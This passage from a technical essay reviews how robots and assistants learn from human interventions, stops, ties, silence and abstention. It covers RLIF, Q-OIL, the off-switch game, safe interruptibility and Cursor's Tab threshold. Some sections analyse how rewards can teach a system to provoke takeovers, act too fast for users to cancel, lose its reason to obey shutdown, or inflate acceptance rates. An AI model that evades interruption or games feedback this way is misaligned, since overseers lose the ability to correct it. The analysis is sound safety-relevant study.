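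The researchers trained the policy on all of this data, good and bad, with a text label marking each action's advantage as positive or negative. On the real task, they gave the policy the positive label so that it would produce the better actions. They labelled every human correction positive, whatever the second model predicted, because they assumed that experts give good corrections.

The final model successfully completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task, and it failed about half as often. For box assembly, each of two rounds of practice used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second. The final model folded and labelled boxes successfully about 90%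 of the time.

These gains come from practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. Two rounds of practice alone increased the number of T-shirts and shorts the robot folded per hour by 50%. In another test of practice alone, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't have found by itself. They did not expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, since people can't intervene with consistent quality and each intervention disrupts the task.

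### Learning from the takeover itself

A person can be right to take over and still handle the situation badly. For example, a safety driver might brake hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, but it would be better to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for learning from the decision to intervene.

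RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a person intervenes, and 0 to every other step. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to collect as few penalties as possible. The person's own actions go into the training data, but the policy doesn't have to imitate them, so it can become better at the task than the person.

The researchers compared RLIF with DAgger and HG-DAgger on simulated tasks, using programs as experts. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, moving a two-legged walker and moving a one-legged hopper. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest experts on each task. A score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

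| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 | 43 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 | 28 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 | 107 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 | 94 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 | 75 |

RLIF performed well even when the expert was very bad at the task. Copying such an expert could be worse than having no expert. On the hopper task, behavioural cloning without any interventions scored 65, far more than either version of DAgger scored with the weakest expert.

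However, the simulated experts were much better at judging actions than at choosing them. They decided whether to intervene using a separate estimate of how good each action was, and they usually intervened when their own action would have been sufficiently better than the robot's. The timing of their interventions therefore contained information that their actions didn't. When interventions were timed randomly, RLIF's score on the walker task with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 19. Making the experts' judgement less accurate also reduced performance.

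In two tests, a person intervened to correct a real robot arm. The robot learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate in six rounds, which took 20 minutes in total, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate in seven rounds. These results show that RLIF can work with a human operator, but not how well it works with operators who have poor judgement.

### When nobody intervenes

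RLIF gives a reward of 0 to every step that doesn't lead to an intervention. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats the lack of an intervention as weak approval. It assumes that the person is watching, lets the robot continue while its behaviour is good enough, and takes over as soon as it isn't.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, sorts a run into three sets. Actions well before the takeover count as good enough, actions just before it count as bad, and the person's own actions are examples to copy. The policy learns a cost Q for each action, with a threshold B between good enough and bad. The losses are

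good enough: max(0, Q − B)

bad: max(0, B − Q)

person's action: the sum over the other actions of max(0, Q_person − Q_other)

When B is 0, a good-enough action has a loss of 0.5 if its cost is 0.5, and a loss of 0 if its cost is −0.1 or −10. The approval is weak because making an acceptable action seem excellent doesn't reduce the loss any further. The robot can drive on a different part of the track from the one the person would choose, as long as it doesn't drift towards the edge.

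Spencer and colleagues argue that HG-DAgger can learn how to return to the track without learning how to stay on it, because it learns only from the person's actions during takeovers. In tests with real and simulated driving, Expert Intervention Learning learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from both interventions and their absence. It models how a person decides when to intervene, and reports learning from only a handful of interventions. The approach depends on this model of the person being accurate. For example, someone who reacts slowly may appear to approve of the action that caused the problem.

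### When people intervene late

Suppose the assistant writes the supplier email, guesses the address, attaches the order and starts sending it, and then the user cancels. The mistake was guessing the address, but RLIF penalizes the step just before the cancellation, when the assistant started sending the email.

Reinforcement learning can still trace the problem to the earlier step, because it values an action partly by the rewards that tend to follow it. A *discount factor*, γ, reduces the effect of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of −1 two steps later counts as −0.9², or −0.81. If users cancel 60% of emails with guessed addresses and 5% of those with addresses from the contacts list, guessing has a value of −0.49 and checking the list has −0.04. Given enough runs of both kinds, the policy learns to check the list, even though every penalty went to the sending step.

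Expert Intervention Learning deals with delays by having the developer choose how much of the run before a takeover counts as bad. If the developer chooses only the last of these four steps, sending counts as bad, but guessing the address counts as good enough. If the developer chooses the last three, guessing the address counts as bad, but so does the harmless step of attaching the order.

Real people do seem to wait before intervening. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, watched eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They estimated how good the robot's situation was at each moment and found that people tended to take over after the robot had been stuck or losing ground for a while. The quality of the robot's latest action barely distinguished moments when people intervened from moments when they didn't.

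*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a similar pattern. People tended to take over when a robot had trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and hand back control once it was through. Both findings suggest that a takeover is more useful for identifying a difficult part of the task than for identifying a single bad action.

To test whether the timing of interventions mattered for research, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who intervenes when progress stalls. They ranked six learning methods by their performance with this simulated person, and the order exactly matched the ranking with real people. Simulated people who reacted to the latest action or intervened at random gave less accurate rankings. Six methods is a small test, and the researchers had tuned the simulated person on real data, but the result is a reason for caution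 about simulations like RLIF's.

### A reward that can encourage takeovers

The people in the *Q-OIL* study also gave imperfect corrections. The final policies usually preferred other actions in the same situations, and the researchers' estimates rated those actions at least as highly. Some corrections simply used a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. These findings cast some doubt on automatically labelling corrections as good, as Amin and colleagues did for π∗0.6, although their operators were experts.

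Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted the robot to try people's corrections without having to copy them exactly, so they gave a bonus reward to each step of an intervention. The obvious way of doing this can teach the robot to make mistakes so that someone will take over. If the bonus is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the action just before the takeover gains 0.9 in value because it leads to the bonus.

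Their solution is to train two *critics*, models that estimate the value of actions. The task critic learns only from the original reward. The other critic, which guides the policy, has the target

reward + bonus for an intervention + γ · (task critic's value of the next step)

Since the bonus isn't used to train the task critic, it can't spread to the action that caused the takeover. Interventions become rarer as the robot improves, so the effect of the bonus fades. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

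RLIF penalises what the robot did before the takeover, while Q-OIL's bonus rewards the robot for trying what the person did during it. But the problem with the simple version of Q-OIL shows that a reward attached to an intervention can change how a policy behaves towards interventions in general.

### What stops teach a system about being stopped

RLIF trains a policy to avoid being interrupted, which it is intended to do by performing the task well. A robot arm fitting a peg has no obvious other way to avoid interruption, but an assistant might learn to send emails too quickly for the user to cancel them. It would then get the same reward of 0 as for an email the user was happy with.

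*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it isn't certain what they are.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Taking the action is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who never makes a mistake, the person will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone because the person can tell whether the action is good, which the robot can't do on its own.

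If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth 5 if the person is wrong 10% of the time, but only 2 if they are wrong 40% of the time, which is no better than acting without permission. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the advantage of waiting always disappears when the person is wrong as often as the robot would be if it simply acted. A robot that is 90% sure its action is right therefore gains from waiting only if the person's error rate is below 10%. Waiting also takes the person's time. In the original example, even a faultless person adds only 4 to the value, so asking isn't worthwhile if the person's time is worth more than that.

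This creates a problem for a system that learns from corrections and stops. The more it learns about what people want, the less it needs to ask them, which is fine if its confidence is justified. Suppose earlier feedback has made the robot 99% sure that an action is good, when the true probability is still 60%. If the person makes mistakes 5% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5.

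Carey (2018) raises a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that mistakes in the set of reward functions a machine considers can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. The argument for respecting an off switch is thus least reliable when the designers have made a mistake, which is when the switch is most needed.

The game also assumes a machine that calculates expected values and treats the person's decision as evidence. Penalising stops, as RLIF does, may produce a machine that has only learned which situations lead to penalties.

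### Learning as if nobody had intervened

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong study which learning algorithms can ignore interruptions when learning, rather than how to give the machine a reason to accept them. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of bringing in boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it back inside. This could teach the robot to stay indoors, even though the person only objects to it being out in the rain.

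Suppose sorting is worth 6, bringing in boxes is worth 10, and being carried inside is worth 0. The robot can't tell whether it's raining until it goes out, and a person interrupts half of its trips. *Q-learning* values going out at 10, the value of the best action available there, which is bringing in boxes. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses what actually happened next, so it averages the successful and interrupted trips and values going out at 5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot learns to stay inside and sort.

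Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot keeps exploring and the interruptions sometimes fail to occur, so that it can learn what happens without them. They also showed that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible but becomes so with a small change. When a person overrides the robot's next action, the modified algorithm updates its estimates using an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

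Their proof covers interruptions that replace the robot's action but don't change its rewards. RLIF deliberately breaks that condition by giving each intervention a reward of −1. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, like Q-learning, can learn from other policies' actions, but a penalty in the reward still affects what it learns. A stop also affects Q-learning if the developer records it as the end of the task. The robot would then learn that going outside sometimes leads to a situation with no further reward.

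Many methods for training language models score the outputs or runs that the policy actually produced, so they are more like Sarsa in this respect. If users stop half of the runs that use a certain strategy, and the stopped runs earn nothing, the strategy's average reward is half what it would have been. Deleting the stopped runs isn't a good solution either, because if users catch most harmful emails before the assistant sends them, the remaining runs will make a dangerous strategy look safe.

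A more basic objection is that while a robot that ignores interruptions won't learn to avoid them, it also won't learn from them. The warehouse robot will keep walking into the rain, and someone will have to keep fetching it. Orseau and Armstrong's goal therefore conflicts with using stops as feedback, unless the developer can separate the information a stop gives about the task from the experience of being stopped.

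One option is to fit a reward model to stops, treating each as a choice between halting and continuing, as Larian and colleagues do. Such a model could learn that emails to guessed addresses are bad without directly rewarding the assistant for sending them faster to avoid cancellation. But if the model wrongly scored such an email highly, the assistant could still have a reason to avoid a stop, so the off-switch problem remains.

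A reward model also learns the user's mistakes, which are hard to detect after a successful stop. A cancelled email never reaches the supplier, so the developer can't tell from the log whether sending it would have been fine.

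## When the person does not judge: skips, ties and silence

Much of a product's log consists of cases where someone could have judged an output but didn't. Suppose an assistant shows two drafts of the supplier email, asks which is better, and records no choice. The user may have found the drafts equally good, been unable to tell which was better, disliked both, or copied one without noticing the question.

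Each case should be handled differently in training. A tie suggests that the two rewards are close, while "can't tell" reveals almost nothing about them, though the developer might ask someone who knows the supplier. If the user disliked both drafts, both rewards should be low, though one may still be much lower than the other. If the user never noticed the question, the developer learns nothing about the drafts or how hard they were to judge.

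A single "no preference" label hides these differences. Suppose 100 missing choices consist of 40 ties, 25 cases of "can't tell", 20 objections to both drafts and 15 unnoticed questions. A developer who treats them all as ties trains the reward model to score the two drafts more equally in 60 pairs where nobody judged them equal. Discarding all 100 loses the 40 real ties and the 20 objections.

### Answer options that keep the cases apart

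Christiano and colleagues told contractors to click "tie" if two clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which a robot had to keep a pendulum upright, they warned contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone comparing two poor behaviours can at best call them equal, and has no way to report that both are poor. For example, two fallen pendulums, both failures, get the same label as two upright ones.

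Adding a "neither" button doesn't fully solve this. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) had language models judge which of two responses was more helpful by answering "A", "B", "Neither" or "Both". "Neither" could mean that the responses were equally helpful or that both were useless.

Asking two questions would be clearer. The first is which draft is better, with the options "A", "B", "about equal" and "can't tell". The second is whether the user would send the better draft as it is, with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". A user can then prefer A and still reject both. A "not now" button lets people dismiss the questions without judging the drafts. If they press nothing, the log should record that they didn't respond and whether the questions were on screen. The second question takes extra time, so a product might ask it only occasionally. According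 to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often leave the reasons for such design choices partly or entirely unstated.

People may also answer when they should have pressed "can't tell". In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people give answers without holding a real opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer therefore can't count on careless answers cancelling out. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, though, since the removed annotators may have differed from the others in their views as well as their consistency.

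Annotators who lean the same way when they have no opinion are a problem for simple corrections. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person responded at random, so their model never predicted a choice with more than 95% probability. That allows for accidental clicks, but not for a shared lean.

### Dropping the item or splitting it in half

Christiano and colleagues left incomparable pairs out of the training data. They kept ties and counted each as half a vote for each clip. With d as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

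−½ · log σ(d) − ½ · log σ(−d)

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.55 when they are three points apart, so training pulls the rewards together. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties still provide significant information as long as they aren't too common.

The half-vote method underestimates how strongly people prefer the better draft when they do choose. The Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability, so the fitted model treats them as if people chose each draft half the time.

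### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians solved this problem decades ago by adding a third outcome to the formula. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, is

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B))

with the same formula for B after swapping the two rewards. A tie gets the remaining probability. When θ is 1 there are no ties, and a larger θ makes them more common. This is the earlier formula for "about equal", with the smallest perceptible difference, δ, equal to log θ.

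Davidson's version, from 1970, is

P(A) = exp(r_A) / D and P(tie) = 2ν · √(exp(r_A) · exp(r_B)) / D

where D = exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + 2ν · √(exp(r_A) · exp(r_B)), and ν controls how common ties are. Davidson wanted the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whether or not people could declare a tie.

Suppose draft A is one point better than draft B, and people call equally good drafts a tie half the time, so θ is 3 and ν is 1. Under Rao–Kupper, people choose A 48% of the time, choose B 11% of the time and declare a tie 42% of the time (figures are rounded). Under Davidson, the figures are 39%, 14% and 47%.

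These probabilities show what happens when a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula instead. With unlimited choices between these two drafts, it would estimate the one-point gap as follows:

| Treatment of ties | Estimate if people follow Rao–Kupper | Estimate if people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Split them half and half | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Use the correct tie formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

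Dropping ties does not distort the estimated reward gap between two drafts if people's judgments follow Davidson's formula, but it exaggerates the gap if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each draft shrinks the gap in both cases. The better draft still has the higher reward, but the size of the gap matters when the developer weighs the reward against a KL penalty or another reward.

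Liu and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks in the Rao–Kupper case when annotators who would have declared a tie are forced to choose and do so at random. When θ is 3, it shrinks by at most 0.51 points, so a five-point gap loses only about 10%, while a one-point gap loses 23%.

Small gaps appear to be common. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose annotators had to choose one response from each pair. Ten reward models trained on the data gave an average gap of between −0.6 and 2.94 points for 83.6% of the pairs. In one pair with a gap of almost zero, a user asked for help with a running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested them, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted.

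### Experiments with ties

Either formula can replace Bradley–Terry in a reward model or in DPO. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives the person's answer, so training on a choice pushes the two responses' rewards apart, and training on a tie pulls them together.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested this on translation and summarisation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

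Ordinary DPO has no way to represent a tie, so it treated the slightly better text in each tied pair as a clear winner. Adding the tied pairs made its results worse at almost every distance from the starting model. With either tie formula, the results were about as good as those of ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, but the policy stayed closer to the starting model.

Chen and colleagues also used each policy's implied rewards to sort new translation pairs into clear preferences and ties. This table shows how often the Rao–Kupper formula sorted them correctly with λ at 0.1.

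| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Training with ties improved overall accuracy but made the model worse at recognising clear preferences.

The first of two approaches Liu and colleagues tried corrects for the shrunken gap in data that has no tie labels. With θ at 5, it raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 53% to 60%. They also used it to train a larger model, with 2.8 billion parameters. Two language models acting as judges chose this model's answers over those of a model trained with ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of the cases where they picked a winner.

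For the second approach, the same two language models labelled ties in HH-RLHF. One found 847 among more than 160,000 pairs, and the other found 3,553. So few ties would hardly affect training, so the researchers built smaller datasets with a higher share of them. The second approach's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share. It was clearest when every pair was a tie, but ordinary DPO is also at its greatest disadvantage then, because it has to learn from choices between responses that are about equally good. The results were somewhat weaker with ties from the model that found more of them.

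Neither paper used ties declared by people. Liu and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The fourfold disagreement between their two judges suggests that results could depend heavily on who decides what counts as a tie.

### How dropping hard items biases the data

Developers often discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers at Meta dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, and that Qwen2's developers used only the best and worst of several responses. When Chen and colleagues tested a model trained only on clear pairs, it usually gave one text in a tied pair a nearly 100% chance of being preferred, when the right answer was closer to 50%.

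Skips can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs are easy and 400 are hard, and annotators judge 90% of the easy pairs but only 30% of the hard ones. The developer gets 540 easy pairs and 120 hard ones, so the share of hard pairs falls from 40% to 18%. If the reward model is right on 85% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, its accuracy on all 1,000 pairs is 75%, but its accuracy on the judged pairs would be about 80%.

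The developer can give each judged pair more weight if similar pairs often go unjudged. Here, each hard pair would count three times as much as an easy one, which would restore the original 600 to 400 balance. This works only if the judged hard pairs resemble the skipped ones. If annotators skip every email that involves contract law, weighting cannot replace the missing judgements, and the developer needs to ask a lawyer to judge those emails.

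### Rating each output on a short scale

Another option is to replace comparisons with *ordinal labels* such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which have an order but no fixed distance between them. Two bad drafts then get a different label from two good ones.

Earlier methods set fixed boundaries between the labels and pushed every output with the same label towards the middle of its range. The method from Kharyal and colleagues needs only the order. It takes one output from each category, ranks them by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the labels. Suppose the labels for three drafts are neutral (1), good (2) and bad (0), but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

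[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

The method uses a smooth approximation of ranks because ordinary ranks change in jumps, which makes them unsuitable for gradient-based training. It never compares two outputs with the same label, so it allows for one good draft being better than another. A tie in a direct comparison gives more information than a shared label, since it shows that the two outputs are close.

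In simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat existing methods based on ratings and preferences. It also beat the earlier rating method in a study where people rated two tasks. Participants varied considerably, but they reported a low mental workload. Christiano and colleagues had found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores in some tasks, but choosing from three words may be easier than choosing a number.

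The scale can also change during training. Early on, when most outputs are poor, people can sort the poor ones into several categories, then merge those categories once better outputs appear. Kharyal and colleagues designed this to follow how people's standards shift over time.

A short scale still needs a separate "can't tell" option. Otherwise, someone who can't judge a draft may choose "neutral", and the developer will mistake a lack of knowledge for a mediocre rating.

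### When silence is evidence

Silence is evidence about an output's quality only to the extent that people stay silent at different rates after good and bad outputs. Suppose 60% of an assistant's drafts are good, and users like 2% of the good ones and 0.2% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, users would like 120 good ones and 8 bad ones, so a liked draft has a 94% chance of being good. The drafts that users don't respond to would include 5,880 good ones and 3,992 bad ones, so each has a 59.6% chance of being good, almost the same as the original 60%.

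Now suppose users edit 80% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones. They leave 5,700 good drafts and 800 bad ones unedited, so an unedited draft has an 88% chance of being good. The lack of an edit is strong evidence that a draft is good here because users edit most bad drafts.

That figure depends on users reading the drafts. If 30% of users never read them, the probability that an unedited draft is good falls to 77%. Recording whether each user opened the draft would let the developer separate the two groups, with the figure still at 88% for users who read their drafts but only 60% for those who didn't. Similarly, Spencer and colleagues could treat a lack of intervention as weak approval because they assumed that the person was watching the robot.

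### Learning from likes and unlabelled outputs

A log of likes contains some outputs that are probably good and many more that could be either. *Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on such data without assuming that the unlabelled outputs are bad. In its simplest form, it assumes that users like only good outputs, and that every good output has the same probability, c, of getting a like. Then

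P(like | output) = c · P(good | output)

The developer fits an ordinary classifier to predict likes, then divides its probabilities by c, the probability that a good draft gets a like. If c is 2% and the classifier gives a draft a 1.5% chance of a like, the draft has a 75% chance of being good. If the user stays silent, this falls only to 74.6%. The developer can add the silent draft to the training data twice, once as good with a weight of 0.746 and once as bad with a weight of 0.254.

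Another approach is to estimate the loss on bad outputs by subtraction. Suppose the developer labels all outputs bad, including the liked ones, and the classifier's average loss is 0.90. Some of that loss comes from good outputs with the wrong label. If the average loss on liked outputs is 1.20 and 60% of all outputs are good, the good outputs account for 0.6 × 1.20 = 0.72, leaving 0.18 for the bad ones. If a large model memorises the liked examples, the remainder can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so the developer may need to set a minimum of zero for the estimate.

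The first approach needs c and the second needs the share of good outputs, and the likes alone don't provide either. Having annotators check a random sample of outputs would give an estimate of both.

The bigger problem is that c is rarely the same for every output. People are more likely to react when they say goodbye, as they did with the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Suppose users like 4% of good goodbyes instead of 2%, and 75% of goodbyes are good. The classifier would correctly predict a 3% chance of a like, but dividing by 2% would give an impossible 150% probability that the message is good. If only 40% of goodbyes were good, the same calculation would give 80%, an error that is harder to notice because the number is plausible.

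A developer can also avoid interpreting silence by fitting the reward model only to judged drafts and then using it to score the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning. The model may still be biased towards the kinds of drafts people chose to judge.

### Learning each person's habit of staying silent

A developer can sometimes learn what silence means from a person's other feedback. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied people training a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 positions every two seconds, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges of the screen. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

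The researchers gave each trainer two parameters. The probability of staying silent is μ₊ after an action that the trainer thinks is correct, and μ₋ after one that the trainer thinks is wrong. Trainers misjudge an action with probability ε. The probability of silence is then

after a correct action: (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

after a wrong action: ε · μ₊ + (1 − ε) · μ₋

Suppose a trainer rewards most correct actions but seldom punishes wrong ones, with μ₊ at 0.1, μ₋ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action had a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that to 14%. If the values of μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, silence raises it to 86%, and if they are equal, silence leaves it at 50%.

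In two studies, volunteers training a cartoon dog used mainly rewards in 125 of 227 sessions, both rewards and punishments in 93, mainly punishments in 6, and little feedback in 3. The researchers had recruited some of them from dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes. Paid online workers training the same dog used both rewards and punishments in 85% of sessions, and mainly rewards in only 14%. Silence therefore often meant "wrong" when it came from the volunteers, but was much less informative from the paid workers.

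Loftin and colleagues' algorithm infers the trainer's habit during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct for some rat positions, the algorithm estimates whether the trainer tends to stay silent after correct or wrong actions there. It uses that estimate to interpret silence at other positions, and updates its estimates of both the habit and the correct actions as more feedback arrives.

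The first volunteer study tested a simpler version, which ignored silence and treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which action was correct. The dog learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numbers to average. This difference shows a benefit from interpreting explicit feedback better, but it is little evidence about silence. In the second study, which tested silence directly, the dog learned every response in 50% of sessions when the algorithm inferred the trainer's habit, compared with 23% when it ignored silence. Only 26 people completed at least one session, and most had experience with dog training, so the conditions favoured a method that learns from silence.

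The researchers also simulated trainers guiding a program across a grid. The table shows the average number of steps before the program identified the intended behaviour.

| Trainer's habit | Program infers the habit | Program ignores silence | Program assumes the correct habit | Program assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | Failed in most runs |

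Habits are harder to infer in a product. The volunteers watched every action, while many users give too little feedback to reveal a pattern. A developer could estimate habits for groups of users, but people within a group may differ. Habits can also change, though trainers in the first volunteer study kept the same strategy throughout about 85% of sessions. The most common change was from mainly rewarding to using both rewards and punishments. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have begun punishing mistakes once the dog was mostly right. When the developer can't tell which habit a user has, the simulations support ignoring silence, which slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

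## When the model declines: setting the reward for not answering

Suppose a user asks which delivery date the supplier promised, and the assistant can't find one in the earlier messages. It can guess or say "I don't know". A lucky guess may earn a thumbs up, but users seldom reward a refusal. Meta's heart classifier gave low scores even to valid refusals. A coding assistant that shows no suggestion gets no label, because the programmer has nothing to accept or reject.

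When the developer turns the log into rewards, they have to choose a reward for declining, or the model will decline too rarely or too often. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 and everything else earns 0, declining earns the same as a suggestion the user doesn't accept, so the model does best by suggesting something every time. If the developer instead rewards the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept, the model does best by showing only the few suggestions that users are almost certain to accept.

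### The threshold rule

Let a success earn a, a failure earn −b and declining earn 0. If the model's chance of success is p, acting earns on average

p · a − (1 − p) · b

which is positive only when

p > b / (a + b)

Suppose an assistant scores 1 for a correct delivery date, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. It should then answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Doubling both the reward and the penalty leaves this threshold at 80%. More generally, if a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and declining earns r, the threshold is (b + r) / (a + b). Rewarding "I don't know" therefore raises the threshold, much as penalising errors more heavily does.

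### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor used this rule to train Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Jain illustrates it with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The threshold is 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

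Tab's behaviour varies at random, and training makes actions that earned a positive reward more probable and those that earned a negative reward less probable. Over many examples, the model should learn to show nothing in situations where programmers accept fewer than a quarter of its suggestions, without ever having to output its chance of success. In some of these situations, no model could predict what the programmer will do next, because the code doesn't contain enough information. Cursor keeps the data on-policy by releasing each new version and collecting the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours.

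Cursor reported in September 2025 that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). With an invented starting rate of 30%, for example, every 100 old suggestions would have led to 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, and the 79 new ones to about 30 and 49. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor made the comparison, and the reward encourages acceptance, so the figures don't show whether programmers worked faster.

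### Filtering suggestions with a second model

An older approach leaves the main model alone and uses a second one to hide its weaker suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion.

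Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out what the threshold should be if the goal is to save programmers time. Ignoring the time it takes to generate a suggestion, their formula is

threshold = checking time / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a programmer needs 2 seconds to check a suggestion, 4 seconds to edit it after accepting it, and 14 seconds to write the code without help. An accepted suggestion saves 8 seconds and a rejected one wastes 2, so the threshold is 2 / (14 − 4), or 20%. The threshold rule gives the same answer when a is 8 and b is 2.

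The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so they trained their filter to predict acceptance instead, using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. One part of the filter decides whether to generate a suggestion, and another decides whether to show it. On past data, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Mozannar and colleagues say only a study with users could show whether this makes programmers more productive.

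A developer can change a filter's threshold without retraining the main model. But neither a filter nor a model like Tab gets feedback on suggestions that it withholds. If it stops showing suggestions in one programming language, no feedback will show whether they have improved. The developer could show a small random sample of these suggestions anyway. Mozannar and colleagues also recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion. Pressing it would override the decision to decline, and the developer could record that as feedback.

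Acceptance can also be a poor measure of usefulness. The first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole, so a model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less. Mozannar and colleagues used an acceptance model to choose how much of a correct solution to show for 164 programming problems. When the prompt already included part of the solution, the model selected no more than the first fifth of the text for over 60 problems.

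### When the model gets another chance

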